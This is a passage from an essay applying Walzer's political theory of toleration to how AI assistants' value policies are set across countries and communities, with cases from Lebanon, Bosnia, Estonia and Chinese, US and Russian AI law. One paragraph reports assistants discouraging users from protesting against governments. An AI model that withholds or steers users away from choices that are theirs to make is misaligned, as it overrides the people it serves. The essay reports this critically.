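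Walzer did not think every government passes this test. The presumption of legitimacy applies to foreigners because they know too little about a country's history, conflicts and loyalties to decide otherwise. Citizens are free to decide that their government is illegitimate, and to rebel. A state can therefore be legitimate in international society and illegitimate at home. The presumption fails only in extreme cases, such as when a government massacres its own people.

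Nicaragua was one of Walzer's examples. A revolt against the Somoza dictatorship failed in 1978, but the rebels won wider support and succeeded in 1979. If a foreign army had overthrown Somoza after the first attempt, Nicaraguans would have lost the chance to build that support and decide among themselves what would replace him.

Walzer gives another example in the same essay that bears more closely on AI. He imagined that Sweden had a chemical which, added to Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would lose their political and religious culture without missing it, and their rights would be more secure. He thought Sweden should not use the chemical, because that culture has value for the Algerians whose lives it has shaped, even though they did not choose it from among alternatives.

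Walzer's critics thought he had confused a people with its rulers. David Luban replied in "The Romance of the Nation-State" (1980) that people often fail to revolt because they fear the police, and that a government may fit them only as the sole of a boot fits a face. Gerald Doppelt argued that a tyrant can violate a people's self-determination as seriously as a foreign invader does, so defending the state is not the same as defending the people. Charles Beitz held that a state's claim to be left alone depends on how just its institutions are, and he doubted that outsiders owe much respect to a common life that many members had no fair chance to shape.

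The critics seem right that silence is poor evidence of consent. But Walzer's point about ignorance is still some reason against sending in armies, which kill people and often misjudge what will happen afterwards. His presumption is better understood as a rule about who may act than as a description of how governments relate to their peoples.

The presumption is less useful to a government that wants a developer's help, because it requires foreigners not to overthrow a regime but does not oblige them to work for it. If OpenAI omits what Emirati law forbids and tells the user about the omission, it is behaving roughly like Walzer's diplomat, who accepts another state's authority without endorsing its views. But if it trained a model to repeat the monarchy's line to the public, it would be helping the government persuade people.

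One could reasonably reply that governments have always spoken for themselves. Nobody expects a ministry's website to give the opposition equal space, and a ministry's assistant could be just as harmless if it has competitors and carries the ministry's name, so that users know whose views they are getting. That defense doesn't cover an assistant that looks like ordinary ChatGPT, or one that is the only tutor a pupil may use.

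The Swedish chemical example, by contrast, is an argument against a developer that wants to improve a country's values. An assistant that nudged millions of Algerians towards its makers' politics, too gently for them to notice, would do the same thing more slowly. But the example does not justify withholding information. The chemical removes people's ability to judge, whereas someone who reads about another country's divorce law can still decide she prefers her own.

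A developer also knows more than Walzer's foreigner about what people want, because it can consult opinion surveys. These often show that a country has no single view for an assistant to adopt. Turks, for example, are almost evenly divided on whether democracy or a strong economy matters more. But surveys are least reliable where people are afraid to answer, which is also where rulers and ruled are likely to differ most.

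Some assistants already defer to governments in ways Walzer's argument would not support. The Oversight Board found that models were more likely to discourage users from protesting against governments that restrict speech, often citing safety and legal risks. Warning a user about prison is sensible, but the decision to protest belongs to the citizens. An assistant that discourages them from protesting applies to citizens a restraint that Walzer asked only of foreigners.

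### Walzer's case for many centres

In *International Society*, a lecture given just after NATO began bombing Serbia, Walzer (1999) compares the society of states with other ways to organise the world. He orders seven arrangements by how centralised they are and judges them by how well they promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom. He warns that these four aims conflict. The table lists the arrangements from most to least centralised, and its last column, which is not Walzer's, gives a rough equivalent for assistants.

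| Arrangement | Who holds power | Equivalent for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Global state | One government, with every person as its direct citizen | One assistant with one value policy |
| Global empire | One dominant nation, which lets others keep some autonomy | One developer that licenses local versions |
| Federation of states | A central government to which states have ceded some powers | A world regulator that can overrule developers and governments |
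| Third degree of pluralism | States, global organisations, strong civic associations and regional unions | Many assistants, with regional regulators and independent monitors |
| Second degree of pluralism | States, global organisations and strong civic associations | Many assistants and independent monitors, but no regional regulators |
| First degree of pluralism | States and weak global organisations, roughly the world of 1999 | Many assistants under national law, with weak global standards |
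| Anarchy | Sovereign states alone | A separate assistant for each state, with no common rules |

Walzer rejects both anarchy and a global state. Anarchy leads to war, war to conquest and empire, and empire to oppression and rebellion, after which the cycle starts again. A global state would end war between states and could redistribute wealth, but to survive it would need its own political culture and its citizens' loyalty. He doubts that it could then accommodate the present range of religions and cultures, since some survive only by staying partly separate from everyone else.

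Walzer is more tempted by the federation, in which oppressed citizens could appeal to a global court and the member states would gradually all become democracies. He admits that as a democrat he ought to like this outcome more than he does. He worries that the centre would impose democracy instead of letting people reach it, or something else, through their own politics.

Walzer prefers the third degree of pluralism because it has the most places from which somebody might act. If a state fails to protect a minority, a regional union, a global organisation or a group of volunteers may protect it instead, and a success in one place can become a model for others. This arrangement also has no single office from which a tyrant could rule the world.

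Walzer acknowledges that this arrangement might have drawbacks and claims only that the other six are worse. No particular body would have the duty to stop a massacre, so everyone might debate until it was too late. The world's poor would have no single arena where they could unite against the forces that oppose equality. People's rights would be less secure in some countries than in others.

### A world of several assistants

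The argument transfers quite well to AI. Even if a single assistant for the whole world had carefully written rules, any mistake it made would occur everywhere at once. If several developers answer the same question, a user who doubts one answer can compare it with another, and a researcher can find what one company's product omits and the rest include.

Governments are now building some of these additional centres. In July 2026, Russia passed a law that lets its government decide when organisations must use only "sovereign" or "national" models, particularly in sensitive areas such as state information systems. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko wants AI models to conform fully to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values" (Interfax, 2026). In March, a ministry had proposed rules that could restrict or ban Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *Russia Proposes Restrictions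 on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media that cites Reuters.

If Russia kept its own assistants and shut out the others, the world would have one more centre, but a person in Kazan would have fewer choices. Walzer's argument depends on several agents being able to reach the same problem. A hundred national assistants, each with a monopoly at home, would be closer to his anarchy than to his third degree of pluralism. The number of independent assistants a given person can use is therefore a better measure than the number in the world, which is only a rough guide.

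The assistants also have to be actually independent of one another. Many local versions will be built on a handful of American and Chinese models, and services that share a model could all repeat its errors. Amayuelas and colleagues found that even models from different companies vary between languages in much the same way.

The state where a developer is based can also cut off models that foreigners rely on, as the American government briefly did with two Anthropic models in June. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government to a jailbreak. In international society, export controls are an ordinary use of sovereignty. Each government decides what may leave or enter its territory, so a user abroad needs permission from both the developer's government and their own. The obvious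 protection is to have suppliers in several countries.

Some of the failures Walzer admits would remain. If an assistant helped a government persecute a minority, other developers could refuse to do the same, but none could stop it. A woman in one country would get a full answer about divorce, while her cousin across the border would get a notice that the law forbids one.

### Variation by jurisdiction above a few red lines

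The international society model supports a value policy that varies by country. Each state's law determines what an assistant may say on its territory, and a short list of red lines applies everywhere. The imperial model also combines a common minimum with local variation, but its centre grants autonomy and can take it away. In international society, the state already has the authority, and the developer's only real choice is whether to operate on the state's terms.

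Sovereignty also restrains governments, because it ends at the border. Thailand may forbid insults to its king in Bangkok, but an assistant that applies Thai law to a user in Brisbane extends Thailand's authority into Australia. The same reasoning favours enacted law over informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official, because a law is at least a public decision that citizens can read and oppose.

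Under this policy, a developer's staff do not have to judge which of two hundred governments deserve respect, and they can usually find out what the law requires. The policy is probably unavoidable to some extent, since a company with offices and employees in a country cannot ignore that country's courts for long.

International society's weakness is that it recognises only groups that have a state, so its borders do not protect stateless peoples from rules made by others. Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Kurdish speakers who asked an assistant the same question about their own history might get answers governed by four different sets of laws, none written by Kurds alone.

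## Consociations, where groups negotiate common rules

Kurds do help make the law in one of those four countries, Iraq. Since 2005 Iraq has by custom had a Kurdish president, a Shia Arab prime minister and a Sunni Arab speaker of parliament. A Kurdish region in the north runs its own schools and security forces. Communities that share power in this way form a consociation, or something close to one.

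Walzer calls consociation "a heroic program" because no imperial official stands outside the communities' quarrels. The communities have usually traded, fought and made peace for generations under a foreign ruler's police, and their leaders bargain when that ruler leaves. These leaders often respect one another and want an arrangement that keeps them in charge of their own communities. Walzer thinks they are most likely to succeed if they agree before nationalist movements mobilise everyone else.

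The political scientist Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of consociational democracy from the late 1960s, gave a fuller account of the institutions. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) he identified four features:

- **Grand coalition.** Leaders of all the main communities govern together, for example in a broad cabinet.
- **Mutual veto.** Each community can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
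- **Proportionality.** Seats, civil service posts and public money follow the size of the communities, sometimes with extra weight for small ones.
- **Group autonomy.** Each community runs the affairs that concern only itself, often including its schools.

The features support one another. A community with two seats in a cabinet of ten needs the veto because its partners could otherwise always outvote it. Vetoes over everything would paralyse the government, but autonomy reduces that danger by letting each community decide many of the most divisive subjects for itself.

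### Lebanon and the census of 1932

Lebanon's last official census, taken in 1932 under French rule, found that slightly more than half the population was Christian. In 1943 Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact, under which the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, counting Druze as Muslims. By the 1960s Christians held 54 seats and Muslims 45.

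Over the following decades more Christians than Muslims emigrated, and Muslim families, especially Shia ones, were larger. By the 1970s most observers believed that Muslims were the majority. No government held a new census, since almost any result would have reopened the dispute over how to divide offices.

Walzer, who based his description of consociations on Lebanon, thinks its communities could in principle have redivided the offices and the money. But nationalist and religious zeal had made them distrust one another, and renegotiation turned into civil war. He thinks each group in a failing consociation fears that the country will become an ordinary nation-state in which it is the minority and has to ask for toleration from former partners who no longer need any in return. The war lasted from 1975 to 1990, and Palestinian armed groups, Israel and Syria also fought in it, so an outdated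 census explains only part of what happened.

The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. Parity is probably more stable than the earlier six-to-five ratio because it isn't meant to reflect the population, so a new census would not directly contradict it. However, a Muslim's vote may count for less than a Christian's. The agreement also committed Lebanon to eventually abolishing the sectarian division of seats, but the country has held several elections since without doing so.

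### Bosnia and the people who belong to no recognised group

Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, reserves the highest offices for three "constituent peoples": Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. Each people has one member of the presidency and five seats in the House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament. Any three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposal threatens its vital interests. The proposal then needs a majority among the delegates of each people.

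Everyone else counts as one of the "others", including members of smaller minorities, people with parents from different groups and people who prefer not to choose a group. None of them could stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* counts 14 excluded national minorities.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rule. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found it discriminatory, by 14 votes to 3 for the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 for the presidency. The judges accepted that the rule had served to restore peace, since the war could not have ended without the consent of the three peoples. But they thought Bosnia had changed considerably since 1995, for example by merging the wartime armies. They did not require it to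 give up power-sharing, which they thought was possible without completely excluding other groups.

The division also excludes some members of the three peoples. A Bosniac who lives in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, cannot stand for the presidency there because that part elects only the Serb member. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Bosnia's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about this in 2006.

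More than a decade after the Strasbourg ruling, Bosnia had still not amended its constitution. In *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*, the Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement, called on the country's leaders to comply. The delay is not very surprising, because the politicians who would have to change the rules hold power under them.

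### What communities would negotiate about an assistant

Neither Walzer nor Lijphart applies consociation to software. An assistant governed in this way would need a body in which communities, and not only the developer's staff, agree on the value policy. Lijphart's features suggest what that body would look like and where it would run into trouble:

| Feature | Equivalent for an assistant | Difficulty |
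|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Delegates of the communities write the common rules, and the developer cannot overrule them | Someone has to decide which communities get delegates |
| Mutual veto | A community can block a common rule on a matter vital to it | The assistant still has to answer users while the delegates disagree |
| Proportionality | Votes, and perhaps money for training data, follow the number of users | Someone has to count users by community |
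| Group autonomy | Each community sets the remaining rules for its own version | Some users belong to no community, or to two |

Deadlock caused by a veto would tend to favour communities whose opinions the model already reflects, which are mostly Western ones. If the delegates cannot agree on how an assistant should discuss blasphemy, the model will still answer questions about it in whatever way its training happened to produce. When a parliament fails to pass a law on blasphemy, by contrast, the old law continues, and at least somebody once chose it.

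### Experiments that asked individuals

Developers have let outsiders help write their rules several times, but the largest experiments collected opinions from individuals. Anthropic ran the best documented one in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to add short statements and vote on them, casting 38,252 votes in total. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant, hateful and nonsensical statements, which left 275.

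Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. One supported by 98% and 50% scores only 0.49, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

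This gives a dissenting group something like a veto, but no way to negotiate. The two groups were statistical clusters without leaders, so neither could accept a rule it disliked in exchange for one it wanted. Clustering could also miss a small religious community whose members voted like their neighbours on most subjects and differed only on the few that mattered most to them.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped, though the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. But both reflected liberal opinion better than conservative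 opinion, and to about the same degree, even though a representative sample of the public had written one of the constitutions. Communities that negotiate a constitution might also find that it changes less of the model's behaviour than they expect.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

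OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and chose which to adopt through internal review. It focused on preferences that participants shared, left disagreements among them for later research, and did not ask them to confirm the final proposals. It also warned that the public was less likely to change the rules with the most authority. The survey was useful, but participants in Kenya or India could not refuse a rule that suited everyone else.

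OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset of individual rankings and the participants' own criteria for a good answer. The company presents it as a tool for understanding disagreement, so it may help researchers see differences that an average conceals. Sam Altman, however, has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity’s moral view" (quoted in Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*). Such an average can be taken without the consent that a consociation requires.

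### Meetings with religious groups

Developers have recently begun to talk to religious and cultural communities as groups. In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) described discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A few weeks earlier, religious leaders had met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it as the first of several around the world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

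These meetings were closer to consultation than bargaining. One participant told Scientific American that Anthropic's staff had said, "These questions have become too big for us." That sounds like a sincere request for advice, but it doesn't give the participants any authority. The Cosmos Institute reports that Anthropic has held more than a dozen such meetings, and that some participants received bound copies of Claude's constitution. None of these accounts mentions a vote or a veto for the religious groups. A covenant could come closer to a consociation if the faiths had to approve its text and the companies had to follow it.

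Fauria describes a more basic objection from the anthropologist Webb Keane, who doubts that religions are sets of moral principles that one can extract and feed to a model. Treating them that way risks favouring traditions that fit this description and distorting those that are mainly about practice.

Negotiation could partly address this objection, because delegates can ask for something other than a principle. An Orthodox Jewish delegation might ask that the assistant stop ruling on questions of ritual law and send people to their rabbi. But negotiation has its own bias towards traditions with recognised leaders. The Catholic Church can send a delegate with authority to make agreements on its behalf, while it is unclear who could do so for Hindus.

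### A constitution that records disagreement

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for national models, with Denmark as the example. A committee of developers and citizens would give each rule one of three labels, including *settled*, if nobody has a serious objection after deliberation, and *underdetermined*, if the committee deliberately leaves the matter open, as it might when the laws of two countries conflict.

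The third label, *contested*, is the most relevant to a consociation. It applies when a disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a constituency, not just scattered individuals. The constitution then contains the main version and the minority's version, with equal standing. The same body drafts both so that the minority's version is not badly written. A model might present both positions, use the minority's version in some services, or leave the matter to a human.

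Recording the losing side shows whether one community loses every time. It also gives that community a reason to stay, since its text is ready for the next revision. But the community has no veto, and the citizens on the committee are chosen by lottery rather than as delegates of a community.

Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half of the committee were developers, all assumed to be honest. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the typical run passed even if every citizen was hostile, but the procedure failed under heavy attack when they held only a quarter.

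These results depend heavily on the assumption that the developers are honest. A committee that is safe because trusted outsiders control most of it is also much closer to an empire than to a consociation, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that more developer seats mean less power for citizens. The simulation also treats each rule as either harmful or harmless from the start, and the members only have to work out which. But communities that disagree about blasphemy disagree about what counts as harm, so the experiment tests resistance to sabotage better than it tests the chances of agreement.

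### Separate models for separate communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) takes a technical approach, in which each community has a small model of its own and a large general model combines their contributions. It works as follows:

1. The researchers make several copies of a small open model and train each on one community's writing. Their first six copies used left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.
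2. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it.
3. The large model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all in one answer, or pick the comment that best fits a value or group the user has named. It can also work out how likely it would be to give each possible answer after reading each comment, and then average these probabilities, weighting each community by, for instance, its share of the population.

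In tests with six large models, the summaries covered on average 68.5% more of the values relevant to a situation. But the final answers reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences came from none of those comments. The general model can therefore leave out a community's view even when that community has its own model.

The weighted averages also came closer to national survey results, but the gap shrank by 25.8% for the United States and only 9.3% for Nigeria, probably because the community models were trained mostly on American and other Western sources. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian culture shrank the gap for Japan and India by a further 5.2% on average, and adding a model for African culture shrank it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Neither addition made the results worse for unrelated countries.

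Adding a community is therefore fairly easy, and in the summary mode no one has to give up a seat, which is an advantage over Lebanon's arrangement. However, a single model for all of Africa represents a continent rather than a community, and training a model on a group's newspapers doesn't give it a mandate from the group. *Modular Pluralism* also warns that hateful groups might seek representation, so someone would still have to decide which groups to admit.

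Apertus is a public example from Switzerland. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The data cover more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which is the main language of about half a percent of the Swiss population. The developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter that draws on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus to guide answers on controversial subjects.

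Apertus represents the country's languages in its data, but French and Italian speakers, as groups, have no veto over the charter. They may not need one, because anyone can download and adapt the model, so a canton could make its own version without asking permission. The cantons also already control most of Swiss schooling, so the developers of a common model have fewer divisive questions to settle.

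### An invented example with three communities

Suppose three communities in a country, the Northerners, Easterners and Coasters, share an assistant for schools and public offices. When they set it up, they made up 50%, 30% and 20% of its users and fixed their voting shares at those figures. They now make up 35%, 30% and 35% of its users.

They disagree about a rule requiring the assistant to refuse to write jokes about the founder of any religion. Support for the rule is 80% among Northerners, 40% among Easterners and 10% among Coasters. Each community splits its votes in proportion to its members' opinions.

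| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.20 × 10 = 54% | The rule passes |
| Current numbers | 0.35 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.35 × 10 = 43.5% | The rule fails |
| Mutual veto | Most Easterners and most Coasters oppose it | Either community can block the rule |

With fixed shares, the Northerners get a rule that most users now oppose, and the Coasters have the same complaint as Lebanon's Muslims in the 1970s. Shares based on current numbers are fairer to users but frighten the Northerners, who joined on the understanding that nobody could outvote them. The veto protects all three communities, but its effect depends on whether the rule is already in force. If it were, the Northerners could veto its repeal despite majority opposition.

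Counting users creates further problems. A community could gain votes by opening extra accounts. The operator would also have to find out which community each user belongs to, by asking or by guessing from their conversations. Bosnia relies on people to declare their own group, which is better than guessing, but a register of users by religion would be dangerous if a hostile government obtained it.

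Giving each community autonomy avoids much of this dispute. Each could decide about the jokes in its own schools, and the common rule would apply only in places all three share, such as the tax office, where an assistant's refusal to joke about prophets would inconvenience very few people.

### Agreed common rules and autonomy in the rest

A consociation supports a value policy in which the communities agree on common rules and each decides the rest for itself. In the imperial model, the centre writes the common rules.

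Lebanon and Bosnia suggest that the communities should settle some terms at the start, while they still trust one another. They could agree on when to review the shares and by what formula, so that a shift in numbers does not reopen the whole bargain. They could also limit the veto to a short list of subjects and decide what the assistant will do if they deadlock. People who belong to none of the groups, or don't wish to say, need a version of the assistant and a say in the common rules. Delegates would still tend to speak for their community's leaders, so internal minorities would need much the same protection as under an empire.

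The developer would also have to give up some power. A consociation lasts only while its communities trust the institutions that protect them, and they would not trust an agreement that the developer could set aside with its next model. They would have more reason to trust a public model, or a contract that binds the developer for several years.

All of this is much more plausible for one country than for the world. The consociations Walzer describes have two or three communities, whereas a global assistant serves thousands, and if each had a veto, there would be hardly any common rules. Walzer thinks that even within a country, a nation-state is now more likely than a consociation, though consociation may be morally better. The largest community's values would then become a public assistant's default, and everyone else would ask for exceptions.

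## Nation-states, where a majority culture sets the public standard

Most countries are nation-states in Walzer's sense, though almost all contain more than one nation. The permanent majority decides what schools teach, which language the courts use and which days are public holidays. Walzer calls the political apparatus "an engine for national reproduction," and he thinks people's wish for their nation to survive justifies it.

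Language is often central to the public standard. Many nations formed partly by replacing regional dialects with the dialect of the centre, and their governments have since been reluctant to accept other languages outside the home and places of worship. Public stories and ceremonies also set a standard for newcomers. Walzer suggests that newcomers to France cannot become French until they can picture their own forebears in the crowd that attacked the Bastille, or at least believe those forebears would have joined it had they lived in Paris.

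A liberal nation-state tolerates minorities as individual citizens, so their members may found private schools, newspapers and charities, but may not run courts with power over one another. Nineteenth-century German Jews hoped to be "German in the street, Jewish at home," a norm that made privacy a condition of toleration.

### The double effect

Walzer argues that nation-states are less tolerant of groups than empires are, but may force groups to be more tolerant of individuals. An Ottoman rabbi had legal authority over the Jews of his community, whereas a rabbi in Paris can lead only those who choose to come. Without coercive power, a minority has to keep its members by offering persuasive doctrines, useful institutions and fairly relaxed terms of membership. Relaxed terms may slowly dissolve the group, but if it closes itself off instead, it will probably keep only a few true believers.

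Walzer also observes that pressure from the majority can strengthen a minority, whose members come to treat their families, neighbourhoods and churches as a homeland to defend. This complicates the double effect, because people defending a homeland are often hard on those who leave it.

### The French headscarf dispute

In 1989 a school in Creil, north of Paris, suspended three girls who refused to take off their Muslim headscarves in class. France's highest administrative court advised that wearing a headscarf did not in itself conflict with secular education, but that schools could act against pressure, proselytising or disruption. Each school then had to decide which headscarves were disruptive.

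Walzer thought France should let the girls wear headscarves while keeping its secular curriculum and calendar. But if a number of girls said that their families were forcing them to cover, and that the permission made this easier, he thought the compromise would have to change. In a nation-state, the right to protection against such coercion takes precedence over the minority's family values.

An official commission heard testimony about such pressure in 2003, and the next year parliament banned pupils in state schools from conspicuously displaying a religious affiliation. The ban also applied to girls who had chosen the headscarf, so it protected some girls by restricting others. Walzer's condition supports reopening the compromise but does not show that a ban was the right replacement.

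The evidence on the consequences is mixed. Aala Abdelgadir and Vasiliki Fouka found in 2020 that the 2004 law reduced Muslim girls' educational attainment. Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete found that Muslim girls' attainment improved after a 1994 government circular asked schools to prohibit conspicuous religious signs. Pressure on a group may free some of its members and drive others out of the institutions that were supposed to help them, so the double effect can happen, but a government cannot count on it.

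### A home culture as the worldwide default

An assistant could resemble a nation-state in two ways, though Walzer does not apply the concept to software. A global developer could treat its home culture as normal everywhere, or a government could require assistants on its territory to express the national creed.

The worldwide default already exists to some extent, since models' answers tend to be closest to opinion in Western countries. People whose customs match the default don't have to mention them. Suppose a woman in Ohio and a woman in Hyderabad both ask how to divide the costs of a wedding. The first may get a usable answer at once, while the second may have to explain her religion, her region and what the two families expect. The second woman can usually get a good answer, but only by asking for an exception and telling a company things about herself that the first could keep private.

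This resembles a minority's position in a nation-state, but nation-states teach their culture deliberately, whereas a developer's default is largely a by-product of training. Developers also can't justify the default as necessary for cultural survival, since American culture doesn't need ChatGPT to spread it in Hyderabad in order to survive.

The woman in Hyderabad also lacks a citizen's protections, though like any user she can send feedback if she dislikes an assistant's default. According to Walzer, the majority in a liberal nation-state tolerates cultural difference much as a government tolerates its opposition, through civil liberties and independent courts. A French Muslim who loses a vote on school dress, for example, can still sue, publish and campaign.

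The default might still help some individuals while putting pressure on their group. If an assistant treats marrying outside one's religion as an ordinary choice, young people in strict communities will hear that view often, and their elders may have to argue for the rule against it instead of assuming it. Some of those young people would be better off, but the group under pressure could be a whole nation with no say over the standard it is adjusting to.

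### Laws on the values of domestic AI

Some governments want to replace this default with one of their own. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* describes authoritarian governments as arguing that their societies should not have to accept Western values embedded in AI. The American government has a different complaint, that developers have built the wrong American values into their models. The rules in China, the United States and Russia differ most in whom they cover:

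| Country | Who must comply | What they must do | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Uphold "core socialist values" and prevent prohibited content | Security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion |
| United States | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral | Documents from the seller, complaints from users and possible loss of the contract |
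| Russia | Organisations that the government selects | Use only "sovereign" or "national" models | Which model the organisation uses |

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require services to uphold the core socialist values. These are an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on who interprets them. The measures also prohibit certain content, such as content that incites subversion or harms the country's image.

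A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, turns this into tests. The 2024 version requires a company to test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history, culture and heroes. Companies may run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it.

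The limit on refusals is the rule that most resembles a nation-state's schooling. A company could try to avoid trouble by having its model decline every question about Chinese history, but the model would then fail for refusing too often. The state wants the assistant to tell the national story as well as leave out the forbidden parts.

The American rules come from the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the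 answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a slanted model could comply if its slant were visible enough.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A seller has to provide at least its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes the seller made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

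The checks depend heavily on what sellers choose to report. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

It is debatable whether these rules impose a creed, because their political purpose is much clearer in the White House order than in the guidance officials have to follow. The order requires neutrality, but it also calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. A developer that wants federal contracts might reasonably worry more about offending one side than the other. But Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's title.

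Russia's Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko wants models to respect the "traditional spiritual and moral values" listed in a 2022 presidential decree, including patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Checking where a model comes from is much easier than checking whether its answer about divorce respects the strong family, so in practice the law of July 2026 may favour loyal suppliers more than any particular answers.

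The German Jews' distinction between street and home shows how the Chinese and American rules differ. The American order covers only what the government buys, so people can still use any assistant they like at home. China's rules cover every service offered to the public, so a church or a minority association could not lawfully offer an assistant with its own view of Chinese politics. They exempt systems that companies and research institutes use only internally, which leaves a small private space. Walzer's liberal nation-state allows minorities their own schools and publishers, but China's rules leave no equivalent room for minorities to offer assistants of their own.

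### Estonia's tutor

Estonian speakers are the permanent majority in Estonia, but they are a tiny minority among the users of any global assistant because only about a million people speak Estonian.

In January 2026 Estonia's AI Leap Foundation, which the state and private companies fund equally, gave upper secondary students a learning app that runs on ChatGPT Edu. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the education ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted it together. A student who wants an essay about Greek gods must first answer questions about its purpose. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for judging whether the app behaves like a good tutor.

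Some of the adaptation has little to do with culture. The foundation's head, Ivo Visak, told GovInsider that a student in distress needs the local emergency number, 112, and Estonian youth services, not advice to call 911.

The curriculum is harder to classify. Walzer thinks all domestic regimes have to teach their own values, so a school tutor will always reproduce the national culture to some extent. It seems more useful to ask how the tutor treats a student whose family remembers events differently. If it teaches that the Soviet Union illegally annexed Estonia in 1940, it passes on a national story that is also accurate. The Red Army's return in 1944 is more difficult to teach, because for most Estonians it began a second occupation, while some Russian-speaking families remember a grandfather who helped defeat Nazi Germany. A tutor can explain both memories and still prepare the student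 for the exam, but treating the family's memory as a mistake to correct would go beyond teaching the curriculum.

So far, the programme seems to exercise fairly little control. Its chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told an Irish parliamentary committee, "We don't control the answers," according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. She also said schools participate voluntarily. Visak says the law treats students' chats as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the student's consent.

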